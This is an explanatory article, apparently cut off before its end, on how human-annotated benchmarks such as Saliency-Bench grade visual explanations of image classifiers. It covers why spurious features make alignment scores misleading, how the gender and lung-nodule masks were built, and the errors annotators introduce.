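# Human-annotated benchmarks for visual explanations, and how spurious features make them misleading

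## What these benchmarks compare

A visual explanation marks the parts of an image on which a computer program supposedly based its decision. Researchers make these explanations mostly for image classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, because classifiers are too complicated for anyone to read directly. A human-annotated benchmark grades an explanation by measuring how closely it matches the region that people marked as relevant to the image's category, such as a radiologist's outline of a lung nodule (a small growth in the lung). But a classifier may rely on something other than what people marked, in which case an accurate explanation gets a poor grade.

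### Classifiers and saliency maps

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. An image classifier takes in this grid and returns one number per category, usually a probability, such as 0.97 for "nodule" and 0.03 for "no nodule". Developers train the classifier on a large set of labelled images rather than writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The classifier can learn to use any pattern that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the task.

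A saliency map is a grid of numbers with the same height and width as the image. Each number is meant to show how much that part of the image mattered to the classifier's output. Software usually displays the map as a coloured overlay, so many papers call it a heatmap. An explanation method is a procedure that produces a saliency map for a given classifier and image. Most of these methods use gradients, perturbations or attention.

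Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output would change if some number inside the classifier changed slightly. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used one for convolutional networks, which are classifiers built from layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last layer of this kind produces a coarse grid, called a feature map, that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the category's score with respect to the map's values, adds the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. In symbols, if y is the score and Aₖ is the k-th feature map, the weight αₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all positions, and the saliency map is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

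Perturbation-based methods alter the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the classifier's internals. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) blacks out random parts of the image many times and records the classifier's confidence each time. A pixel's saliency is the average confidence over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible. In one example, a classifier detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

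Attention-based methods use the attention weights that some classifiers already compute. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, at each layer, updates its description of each patch by mixing in descriptions of other patches in proportions set by the attention weights. By the upper layers, each description contains information from every patch, so the last layer's weights reveal little about the original input. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. It averages each layer's table of weights with an identity matrix, to account for the part of each description that passes through unchanged, and then multiplies the tables from all layers together. They worked with text. In a small six-layer language model, the last layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with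 the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.71 for the rollout weights. Researchers now apply the same procedure to image patches.

### Why use reference masks

These methods often give different maps for the same classifier and image, and judging between them by eye is slow. Selvaraju and colleagues showed their visualisations to 43 paid online workers, collecting nine ratings per image, to learn whether people could tell which of two object categories a visualisation explained. They recruited 54 workers to test whether the visualisations also helped people spot the more reliable of two classifiers. A new method or set of images would need another round of human ratings.

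The ratings also vary between raters, even among experts. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) had physicians rate the quality of heatmaps, and they barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.16. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, was −0.017. People may also misread the maps. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at saliency maps and judged whether the pictured object or a caption in the image had mattered more to the classifier. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right.

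A reference mask is the region of an image that a benchmark treats as the correct explanation, and it takes the place of a panel of judges. People mark the region, or researchers take it from an existing object outline. Once the masks exist, a program can score any number of saliency maps against them with little extra work. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight such datasets, with subjects ranging from a person's gender in a photograph to lung nodules in CT scans and prohibited items in security X-rays.

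Such a score measures alignment, which is how well the saliency map matches the reference mask, for instance by how much their areas overlap. Many papers call this plausibility. The score can differ from expert opinion. In the medical imaging study, the physicians' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with the standard overlap score.

### Alignment and faithfulness

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well a saliency map reflects what the classifier used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a strict definition, in which the explanation should identify every image region that substantially influences the output and no others. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that many papers confuse faithfulness with plausibility and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that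 a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the program made the prediction.

The 2023 version of Saliency-Bench formally distinguishes alignment from faithfulness. For an image I, a classifier f and an explanation method g, the saliency map is E = g(f, I). Alignment is a comparison d(E, A) between the saliency map and the reference mask A, while faithfulness is a quantity h(E, f, I) that depends on the map, the classifier and the image.

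The classifier f does not appear in d(E, A). Anyone can compute alignment from just the map and the mask, and annotators can draw A before anybody has trained f. Computing h requires running the classifier, for example to check whether its confidence falls when the highlighted pixels are removed. The mask A does not appear in h, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should not, because people cannot say which explanation is faithful. If they already understood the model, they would not need an explanation, and their labels bring in their views of what the model ought to do.

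Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gap with an imagined set of lung scans. Every scan that contains a nodule also carries a watermark, and the classifier learns to detect the watermark. The watermark is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the data but is not what the task is about. Using it to classify the scans is called shortcut reliance, and on these scans the classifier may be right every time. A saliency map that highlights the watermark is faithful, because the watermark produced the output, but it has no alignment, because it misses the radiologist's outline. A map that highlighted the nodule would be well aligned but would mislead people about what the classifier had used.

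In *Evaluating Explainability*, a proposal from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case, in which a classifier uses patient information in the image background to separate sick from healthy patients. An explanation that highlights this information scores low on plausibility and high on fidelity, and they conclude that evaluators should measure the two independently. But their recommended procedure tests plausibility before fidelity, and only explanation methods that pass both tests go on to medical experts, so it could screen out the explanation that exposes the flawed classifier. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) takes nearly the opposite position, calling implausible explanations the "really useful" ones. That is too strong as a general rule, since an explanation can also look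 implausible because it is wrong.

### Three causes of a low score

If the saliency map for a nodule scan barely overlaps the radiologist's outline, the classifier may have used something else, and the map may show this correctly. Watermarks are an extreme case, but ordinary surroundings have the same effect. Petsiuk and colleagues mention a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and another that recognises a car partly by the road. In the car example, a score based on a box around the car would penalise the explanation for highlighting the road.

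Selvaraju and colleagues found a real example when they trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the classifier had learned this association. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Masks drawn around coats and stethoscopes would have given the original maps a low score, even though the researchers discovered the bias by looking at those maps.

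The classifier may instead have used the nodule, and the explanation method failed to show it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple example of this failure. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient at that point gives x no importance, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight path from a blank image to the real one, so that the contributions sum to the difference between the outputs for the two images.

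Grad-CAM has a different weakness, which matters for small targets such as nodules. For a classifier of the common VGG type, its map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that no map can show detail smaller than one cell, and that Grad-CAM's averaging dilutes the signal from a small lesion into the surrounding background.

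Explanation methods can score very differently on the same classifier. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) blacked out pixels in images of semiconductor wafers, most salient first, and tracked the classifier's confidence. For three classifiers, the area under the confidence curve (lower is better) was between 0.432 and 0.525 with Grad-CAM and about 0.1 with RISE. Some of that gap may come from the test, which blacks out pixels much as RISE does.

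The human mask can also be wrong. An annotator may draw carelessly or rely on a stereotype about what should matter, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the human annotations in their gender dataset may be biased. Even a carefully drawn mask can leave out relevant evidence. Lago and colleagues note that radiologists often consider the anatomy around a lesion when they make a decision, so a mask that stops at the lesion's edge omits evidence that experts use. A classifier that used the same surroundings would score lower as a result.

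Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that no annotations exist for what a classifier relied on, because that evidence is internal to the classifier. The available annotations mark where the target is. How well human judgement can substitute for the missing evidence seems to depend on the task. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) treated records of where people looked as if they were saliency maps. These human maps were less faithful than the output of existing explanation methods for image classification, but more faithful in most cases for two object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them.

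A low score could have any of these causes. In a later version of Saliency-Bench, Grad-CAM's maps for one nodule classifier had an average overlap score of 0.0967, where 1 is a perfect match. The classifier may have relied on other tissue, Grad-CAM's grid may have been too coarse, or the outlines may have been too tight. Zhang and colleagues tend to blame the explanation method, but their overlap scores cannot rule out the other two causes. For example, they suggest that Integrated Gradients "may struggle with certain types of medical images" after it scored 0.1105 on nodules with a second classifier, although Grad-CAM scored lower, at 0.0789, with the same classifier.

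Before most of the current benchmarks existed, Sundararajan and colleagues considered several empirical tests, including the share of a saliency map that falls inside a human-drawn box. They found none that could separate errors in the model from errors in the explanation method, so they turned to mathematical axioms. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) likewise says it is impossible to tell whether a wrong-looking heatmap comes from the method or from what the network learned.

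When several explanation methods are tested on the same classifier and masks, any difference in score comes from the methods, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate map. For the classifier that relies on a watermark, the method that wrongly highlights the nodule scores highest. Finding out what that classifier uses requires erasing the watermark and running the scan through the classifier again.

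## Building the gender and nodule datasets

An alignment score depends on the reference mask, so it matters who drew the mask and what question they were answering. Saliency-Bench is a good example because its eight datasets get their masks in three ways. Zhang, Gu and colleagues described the first version in *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation* (October 2023). The third version, from March 2025, uses the current name, has a slightly different list of datasets and includes an appendix on the annotation process.

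### Three sources of masks

For the gender and scene datasets, people drew masks specifically to explain a classification, marking the parts of a photograph that helped them tell whether it showed a man or a woman, or a natural or an urban scene. For the lung nodules, Zhang and colleagues reused outlines that radiologists had made to record where the lesions were. For pets and everyday objects, they used existing outlines of the animal or object as "proxies" for a human explanation.

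Their table of datasets labels the pet and object masks "foreground extraction" and all the others "human annotation". But people also traced the outlines in the object dataset by hand, and neither a radiologist outlining a nodule nor someone tracing a dog is explaining a classification. In the 2023 version, only the gender and scene annotators were asked to do that. Their masks cover 3,822 images, about 14% of the collection if the more than one million security X-rays are excluded.

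### Selecting the gender photographs

The gender images come from Microsoft COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with written captions and outlines of 80 kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues took the gender labels from the captions, keeping images whose captions contained "man" or "woman". They then removed images whose captions included both words, images that showed several people, and images in which the person was too hard to make out. The 2023 version has 1,736 images, half of men and half of women, each with a label and a mask.

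The procedure predates the benchmark. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied nearly the same filters to COCO, then picked images by hand until they had 2,500 of women and 2,500 of men. They were studying explanation-guided training, in which a classifier learns from masks as well as labels, and wanted a task where classifiers often rely on the surroundings. A few months later, in *RES*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) used the same filters for a smaller set of 1,600 images and collected masks for all of them. Several of the same researchers, most of them at Emory University, then built the benchmark.

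The 2025 version lists 5,000 gender images with 3,454 masks. The image count matches that of the original set from *Aligning Eyes*, so Zhang and colleagues probably went back to that set. At least 1,546 images have no mask. In the first of the two studies in *Aligning Eyes*, Gao and colleagues needed masks for only 1,045 images, 295 to retrain the classifier and 750 to test it. Most of the 3,454 masks must therefore come from other annotation work.

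Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a separate COCO gender set of 2,000 images. They used COCO's outlines of people to find images with exactly one person, so they didn't have to rely on caption writers to mention everyone in view. They then searched the captions for six words ("man", "men", "male" and the three female equivalents) and checked the results by hand.

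The descriptions of the benchmark's own filters differ slightly. The caption words are "man" and "woman" in the 2023 paper, but "men" and "women" on the project's website, in *Overview of datasets*, and in both 2022 papers. The plural words alone would select mostly photographs of groups, which the next filter would remove, so the search probably covered the singular as well. The limit on the number of people per image also varies. Gao and colleagues removed images with more than two people, while Zhang and colleagues removed images with "multiple individuals", so a photograph of two men would pass the first filter and fail the second. People also made the final selection by eye, so nobody could rebuild the exact set from these descriptions.

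Each filter makes the labels more certain but the dataset less like ordinary photographs. The caption filter drops images whose captions all use gender-neutral words such as "skier" or "person", and gender is often hard to see in these images. The filter for unrecognisable figures removes more such images. A classifier benefits most from using the background when the person is small, distant or turned away, so the filters probably remove many of the images on which it would rely most on shortcuts.

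Another drawback of dropping photographs that mention both genders is that it removes images whose background can't be used to tell men from women, such as a picture of a man and a woman on the same ski slope. In the images that remain, each background is paired with a single label. Including equal numbers of men and women does not solve this, because snowboards can still appear more often with the men. Gao and colleagues point out that such associations, for example between kitchenware and women, can survive in a balanced dataset.

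The gender label has two options and records how a caption writer described a stranger in a photograph. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two categories do not reflect the diversity of gender, and say they chose the task because it is simple and widely used in fairness research. Sun and colleagues add that automatic gender recognition relies mainly on physical characteristics, which can disadvantage gender minorities.

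### Drawing and reviewing the regions

Gao and colleagues describe the drawing task in the appendix to *RES*. The annotator first decides whether they can identify the person's gender, then draws around the areas that helped them do so. The software converts the drawing into a grid the same size as the image, with 1 for each pixel inside the marked areas and 0 for the rest. In the 2025 version of the benchmark, five annotators did this for the gender and scene datasets, with instructions to highlight the key areas they believed contributed to the decision. The appendix does not specify whether all five drew on every image or divided the images among themselves.

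The regions that provide evidence of a person's gender differ from an outline of the person. Zhang and colleagues note that these regions are typically facial features. Suppose the face fills a tenth of the outline. A saliency map that covers exactly the face would overlap perfectly with a mask of the face, but its overlap score with the outline would be only 0.1, because the two share a tenth of their combined area.

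In *RES*, Gao and colleagues also observe that annotators usually mark a few regions, enough to convince someone of the decision, and do not search for every region that might be relevant. In their example, an annotator explaining why a photograph shows wild nature circled some wildflowers, missed one and cut off the edges of others. A zero in the grid can therefore mean either that the annotator considered the pixel irrelevant or that they had already marked enough.

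Some of the early masks began as corrections to a saliency map. In *Aligning Eyes*, an annotator reviewed a classifier's Grad-CAM maps for 750 images. A map counted as reasonable only if the highlighted area contained enough detail to identify the person's gender and no unnecessary details, and 232 maps failed. The annotator then drew a better region for each of these images and for the ones that the classifier had labelled wrongly, 295 images in all.

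An annotator who has just seen a saliency map may draw a different region from one who starts with a clean photograph. For example, they might keep the part of the map that looked sensible and erase the rest, and the resulting mask would favour explanation methods that produce similar maps. The published descriptions of Saliency-Bench do not distinguish masks drawn by annotators who had seen a saliency map from the others, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

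According to the 2025 appendix, several evaluators then checked the marked regions using a second piece of software, to ensure quality and remove individual biases. From its description in the appendix, this software seems to have had a different purpose. It displays five saliency maps from classifiers in random order, and evaluators judge whether each one shows the necessary details, whether it shows unnecessary ones, and how good it is on a scale from 1 to 5. Evaluators could answer the same questions about a human drawing, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the procedure, and the appendix does not report how many drawings evaluators rejected or changed. A review like this should catch careless drawing, but it is less likely to catch a mistaken belief about what indicates gender if the reviewers share it.

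### The "counterfactual" masks

In the 2023 version, the gender and scene datasets have two kinds of mask, "factual" and "counterfactual". The name "counterfactual" is confusing because these images are unchanged, whereas in research on explanations the word usually means a changed input, such as the smallest edit to an image that would change the classifier's answer.

*RES* has the clearest definition. Gao and colleagues use two grids for each image, F and C. F is 1 at every pixel that should have high importance, and C is 1 at every pixel that should have low importance. The difference F − C is 1 where the annotator accepted a pixel as evidence, −1 where they rejected it and 0 where they made no mark. In a photograph of a man with a snowboard, an annotator might put his face in F and the snowboard in C, and leave the sky unmarked. Because annotators tend to stop early, the training method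 in *RES* ignores unmarked pixels, so that it does not penalise a classifier for using evidence the annotator left out.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues explained the two kinds of mask differently. They wrote that factual masks belong to images in which the captioned gender is clearly present, and counterfactual masks to images in which it is not visually identifiable. Under that definition, the two kinds would apply to different images, whereas in *RES* they apply to different pixels. Their definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the dataset, because the filters had already removed people whom nobody could recognise. The scene dataset also has counterfactual masks, though its images have no captioned gender. The definition in *RES* fits both datasets better.

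Anyone who uses the files needs to know which account is right. If C marks what an annotator rejected, but a researcher mistakes it for the explanation of a difficult image, a saliency map that highlights the snowboard will score well. Used properly, the negative marks would be rare and useful, because they record which parts of an image people suspected of misleading the classifier. But the benchmark's overlap formulas don't use them and compare the saliency map only with a single mask, A.

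### From CT scans to nodule masks

The nodule dataset comes from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans from lung cancer screening, in which up to four experienced chest radiologists marked the lesions on each scan. Each scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections, or slices. To make images for an ordinary classifier, Zhang and colleagues had to combine the radiologists' outlines, choose one slice, resize it and find examples without a nodule.

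They combined the outlines with a rule of at least 50% agreement. The 2023 paper presents this as a test for the whole nodule, which counts as positive if at least half of the radiologists agree on it. *MAGI* (2023), a paper from the same group that uses what appears to be the same data, describes the rule as a separate vote on each pixel. If n radiologists drew outlines, and Eᵢ(p) is 1 when radiologist i included pixel p and 0 otherwise, then the combined mask is

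A(p) = 1 if (E₁(p) + … + Eₙ(p)) / n ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

A pixel needs two votes when there are four outlines, and also when there are three, because one vote is only a third. With two outlines, one vote is enough, so the mask includes everything that either radiologist outlined. The rule is therefore looser for some nodules than for others. The descriptions do not make clear whether n counts only the radiologists who outlined the nodule or everyone who read the scan. If one radiologist outlined a nodule and three missed it, the mask would be that full outline under the first interpretation and empty under the second.

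The vote also discards the disagreement among the radiologists. A pixel in the centre of the nodule that all four included and a pixel at the edge that only two included are both labelled 1. A saliency map is therefore penalised as much for each disputed edge pixel it leaves out as for each central one.

Next, the researchers kept one image per nodule, the central slice along the length of the body. This slice usually shows the nodule near its widest, which gives a reasonably large mask. It leaves out the top and bottom, where the nodule is smaller and harder to see, and the surrounding slices that radiologists use. A blood vessel that runs straight through a slice can look like a small round nodule, and a radiologist can tell the difference by scrolling up and down to see whether the spot continues as a tube. The radiologists could use the full stack when they drew their outlines, but the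 classifier gets only one slice, so its input lacks some of the evidence behind the reference mask.

The researchers then resized the slice to 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size for image classifiers. CT slices are normally 512 pixels on each side. If the researchers shrank the whole slice, a nodule ten pixels wide became about four pixels wide, which would fit easily inside a single 16-pixel cell of a Grad-CAM map. However, *MAGI* refers to "keeping the dimension as 224×224", which could mean that the researchers cut out a piece of the slice at its original scale, leaving the nodule ten pixels wide.

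*MAGI* also roughened each radiologist's outline before taking the 50% vote, flipping pixels along the edge to imitate careless annotators. The benchmark papers don't mention this step, but the two datasets have identical counts, so anyone who reuses the masks should check which version they have.

### Why negative images have no mask

The result is 2,625 images with a nodule and 65,505 without. The table in the 2023 paper counts only the positives, giving the dataset's size as 2,625. With about 25 negatives for every positive, a classifier that always answered "no nodule" would be right 96% of the time on the full set. For its experiments, *MAGI* used balanced samples of 100 images for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing.

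Zhang and colleagues took the negative images from areas around the nodules. The positive and negative images therefore come from the same patients and scanners, so the classifier cannot separate them by differences between scanners. (The pancreas dataset lacks this protection, since its healthy and diseased scans come from different collections.) But the cropping may introduce other differences. For example, if nodules always sit near the middle of the image while the negatives come from off to one side, the classifier could predict the label from the position of the surrounding anatomy.

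None of the 65,505 negatives has a mask, because they contain no nodule to outline. The evidence that a lung has no nodule is spread over the whole image, since every part has to be clear. With an empty mask, any saliency map that highlighted something would have an overlap score of zero, however accurate it was. Likewise, only the security X-rays that contain a prohibited item have masks in the 2025 appendix.

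The gender dataset avoids this problem because images in both of its categories contain features that annotators can mark. A dataset of faces with and without glasses, which appeared in the 2023 version, also avoids it, because missing glasses have an obvious location, whereas a missing nodule could have been anywhere in the lung. Zhang and colleagues built the masks for this dataset from existing outlines of glasses and of eyes. Every image has a mask, so the masks for faces without glasses presumably mark the eyes.

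As a result, the alignment scores for nodules cover only images that contain a nodule. The classifier from the watermark example must also predict "no nodule" when the watermark is absent, but the scores leave out those predictions.

### The other datasets

Each version of the benchmark has six more datasets, but the table has seven rows because Zhang and colleagues replaced the glasses dataset with one about human actions.

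| Dataset | Original images | Size | What the masks show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Places365, photographs of places | 2,086 (2023) | Regions that people marked as showing nature or a city |
| Pancreatic tumours | CT scans from two public collections | 281 with a tumour, 80 without (2023) | Medical outlines of the tumours |
| Prohibited items | SIXray, security X-rays | 1,059,231 (2023) | Boxes or outlines around the items |
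| Pets | Oxford-IIIT Pet, 37 breeds of cat and dog | 7,349 (2023) | Outline of the animal |
| Objects | PASCAL VOC 2012, 20 categories | 11,540 (2023), 4,318 (2025) | Outline of the object |
| Glasses (2023 only) | CelebAMask-HQ, photographs of faces | 885 | Outlines of eyes and glasses |
| Actions (2025 only) | ACT-X, photographs with questions and answers about activities | 11,511 | Regions that justify the answer |

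The scene labels come from the photographs' original categories. Six categories, such as "pond" and "rainforest", count as nature, and six others, such as "bridge" and "campus", count as urban. A photograph of a campus full of trees is therefore labeled urban, and an annotator has to find something in it that looks like a city.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the object dataset from 11,540 images to 4,318 with a new filter, which removed every image containing more than one category of object. This makes it clear which outline belongs to the label, but it also removes the pictures in which a classifier would have to pick out one object among others. The 2025 paper's description of the dataset gives the original size first and the final size later. The project's website still lists the datasets and sizes from 2023.

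The action dataset began as questions and answers about photographs. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, to select the question-answer pairs that could become classification problems. The dataset covers 127 kinds of action. Its masks come from ACT-X, a dataset of explanations, so they resemble the gender masks more than the pet outlines. The 2025 table nevertheless lists them as foreground extraction, and the text calls the task object classification.

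The accounts also conflict on a more important point, which is who annotated the pancreas scans. According to the main text, a medical student made the original outlines and a radiologist reviewed and refined them. According to the 2025 appendix, four experienced radiologists annotated the scans independently and then reached a consensus. The main text is probably right, because the appendix covers the lung and pancreas datasets in the same sentence, and its description matches how the lung scans were annotated. If so, each pancreas mask comes from a single refined outline rather than a consensus among experts.

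It is also unclear which slice of each pancreas scan the dataset contains. Zhang and colleagues describe a random choice along the length of the body, while the *MAGI* researchers report the same preparation as for the lungs, which means the middle slice. A random slice could miss the tumour unless the choice was limited to slices that contain it. The dataset is also small. The 2025 benchmark sets aside 15% of each dataset for testing, or about 42 of the 281 pancreas scans, so a few unusual masks could shift the average score.

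The sources describe the masks for the security X-rays in three different ways. According to the main text of the 2023 paper, experienced inspectors annotated each X-ray "at the image level", which would mean a label for the whole picture and no marked region. The table in the same paper lists rectangular boxes, and the 2025 appendix refers to segmentation masks, which follow the shape of the item. The choice affects the scores because a box around a pair of open scissors is mostly background, so a saliency map that traced the blades exactly would overlap with only a small part of the box.

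The listed size of 1,059,231 is also misleading. Zhang and colleagues define size as the number of images with both a label and an explanation, but they also say that X-rays without a prohibited item have no mask. For alignment, the relevant size is the number of X-rays with a mask.

### Object outlines as stand-ins for explanations

An outline of a dog marks where the dog is, but a classifier that sorts pets has to find features that distinguish dogs from cats. Fur, legs and a tail all lie inside the outline, and cats have them too. The shape of the muzzle might be enough to tell the two apart. If the dog's head takes up a fifth of the outline, a saliency map that covers exactly the head has an overlap score of 0.2. A map that spreads evenly over the whole animal has a score of 1, even if the classifier used only the head.

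Zhang and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that an outline matches the areas a person might identify if asked to explain the label. Experience with *RES* suggests otherwise, because people who had to explain a classification marked only a few convincing regions. An annotator doing the same here would probably circle the dog's face and leave out its back legs. The researchers could have tested their claim by asking annotators to mark a few hundred of the pet images and comparing the drawings with the outlines, but they report no such comparison.

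In the 2025 version, each pet photograph has one label for cat or dog and another for breed, but the same outline also serves as the reference mask for both. A good explanation would differ between the two, because telling a beagle from a basset hound takes different evidence, such as leg length, than telling a dog from a cat.

Outlines already exist in large numbers, have accurate edges, and do not depend on anyone's theory of what makes a dog look like a dog. They work well for the narrower question of whether a classifier used the object or its surroundings. *Women also Snowboard* (2018), a study of gender bias in programs that write captions for photographs, used COCO's outlines of people for this purpose. It enlarged each saliency map for a gendered word to the size of the image and used the outline to check whether the map focused on the person. The outline sets an outer limit on where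 the evidence should be, without implying that everything inside it matters. A map that highlights a snowboard therefore fails the check, but a map that highlights only the face should not be penalised for leaving out the legs.

How well an outline works as an explanation depends on the task. In detecting a nodule, its position is most of the answer, so the radiologists' outlines are close to an explanation, although they leave out the surrounding tissue. Outlines would be much less useful for judging whether a nodule looks cancerous, because they show only where to look for evidence such as an irregular edge.

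Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *FunnyNodules* that few medical datasets record such reasons, so they generate artificial images. A program draws abstract shapes that resemble nodules and controls properties such as roundness, margin sharpness and spiculation (fine spikes radiating from the edge). A fixed rule assigns each shape to a category based on its combination of properties. Researchers therefore know which properties determine the label, and can test whether a classifier used the spikes or merely looked in the right place. The shapes are much simpler than real tissue, so a method that works on them could still fail on a CT scan.

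## Errors and biases that annotators introduce

A known rule determines each label in the FunnyNodules images. For real photographs and scans, the reference mask depends on people's judgement, which can be wrong. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when several people annotate the same image, but adding more annotators doesn't remove the mistakes they all make.

### Disagreement about what to mark

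Radiologists disagree about whether a nodule is there, as well as about where it ends. The team that built LIDC-IDRI, the source of Saliency-Bench's nodule masks, reports that at least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four did so for only 928 (35%). The 3 mm limit probably causes some of this disagreement, because the radiologists outlined nodules of that size or larger but marked only the centre of smaller ones. If one radiologist judged a nodule to be 2.9 mm wide and another 3.1 mm, only the second drew an outline.

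Many nodules in LIDC-IDRI have an outline from only one radiologist. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2021) extracted 2,505 nodules from the dataset, of which 666 had been scored by only one radiologist. Saliency-Bench probably includes most nodules of this kind, because it has 2,625 nodule images, one per nodule, and Qin and colleagues found only 1,839 nodules that at least two radiologists had scored. Its 50% agreement rule therefore seems to count only the radiologists who outlined the nodule, so a lone radiologist would always have a majority. If so, roughly a quarter of the nodule masks come from one radiologist.

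The same radiologist can also annotate the same scan differently on different days. *LUCQUE* (Topalis, Lemaréchal et al., 2026) introduces a collection of 1,678 lung screening scans from Québec. A radiologist with four years of experience annotated all of them, then re-annotated 51 at least four months later. The radiologist found 56 nodules both times, 6 only the first time and 21 only the second time. A first-year trainee who read the same 51 scans marked 32 of the nodules from the radiologist's first reading, left out 29 and added 7 others. The two agreed on 47% of the nodules that either had marked, compared with 67% for the radiologist's two readings. Some of that gap probably comes from the trainee's inexperience.

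Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, call this kind of disagreement "ontological uncertainty", because the experts differ on what counts as a nodule. Reading the scan more carefully would reveal an overlooked nodule, but it would not settle whether a faint spot is one. Radiologists would therefore disagree about whether a saliency map that highlights the spot is right.

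### Seeing other people's marks

Qin and colleagues explain that each LIDC-IDRI radiologist first marked the scan independently, then reviewed it again while seeing the other radiologists' anonymised marks. The radiologists could change their own marks but did not have to reach a consensus.

The review lets radiologists add nodules they missed. It also encourages conformity, because a radiologist who sees that three colleagues left a spot unmarked may delete their own mark. Both changes bring the readings closer together, so agreement after the first round was probably lower than 35%. Anyone who treats the four outlines as independent measurements will overestimate how certain the mask is.

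Software can influence annotators in a similar way. Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse, a tool for finding and correcting a classifier's reliance on surrounding objects. For each image that needs correction, it displays a "reasonable" boundary that leaves those objects out, and the user confirms it. This saves a lot of drawing, but it also means the tool rules out surrounding objects, such as a snowboard, as legitimate evidence before the user makes a judgment.

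### Stereotypes about gender

When a photograph doesn't show enough, annotators may fill in what they expect. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied gender labels for people whose gender was hard to see. Their COCO labels came from captions, much like those in Saliency-Bench. They considered a person's gender unlikely to be identifiable if the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or if face-detection software found no face. Of the images that met this condition, 77% had a male label. In OpenImages, another large photo collection, the figure was 69%.

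Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators default to "male" when they cannot tell a person's gender, and that they take cues from the scene. When gender was hard to see, male labels were 4.5 times as common as female labels in outdoor transport scenes and 2.9 times as common in outdoor sports scenes and parks, but only 1.2 times as common in shops and restaurants.

These numbers are consistent with the conclusion but do not prove it. Wang and colleagues do not report the male share among clearly visible people, so the 77% cannot be compared with it, and men may really be more common in photographs of sport. Face detectors also miss people who have turned away from the camera, even when their hair and clothes are clearly visible. Measuring the error directly would require photographs of people who had stated their own gender.

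Saliency-Bench avoids the worst of this problem because its filters removed people whom nobody could recognise, but stereotypes can still affect the masks. A "gender region" depends on a caption writer's impression of a stranger and an annotator's belief about which features justify that impression. If the annotator circles a woman's long hair, the mask marks a feature commonly associated with women as the correct evidence of gender. A classifier that has learned the same association then gets a high alignment score, although it may misclassify men with long hair.

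There is also an ethical objection to the task. Wang and colleagues point out that a photograph cannot reveal a person's gender identity or their sex assigned at birth. They recommend that dataset builders delete the labels of people whose gender is clearly impossible to determine, and they ask whether anyone should assign such labels at all.

Researchers need the labels to detect bias, and Wang and colleagues use them this way. This is a good reason to keep the labels, but a weaker reason to keep the masks. A label records that someone perceived a person as a woman, while a mask marks parts of that person's appearance as the evidence. Explanations then score higher on the benchmark for highlighting those parts.

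### Imprecise and incomplete drawings

Annotators who know which regions matter can still mark them inaccurately. Gao and colleagues designed RES on the assumption that people misplace edges and stop before marking everything relevant. The repeat readings in LUCQUE give an idea of how large these errors are, at least for nodules.

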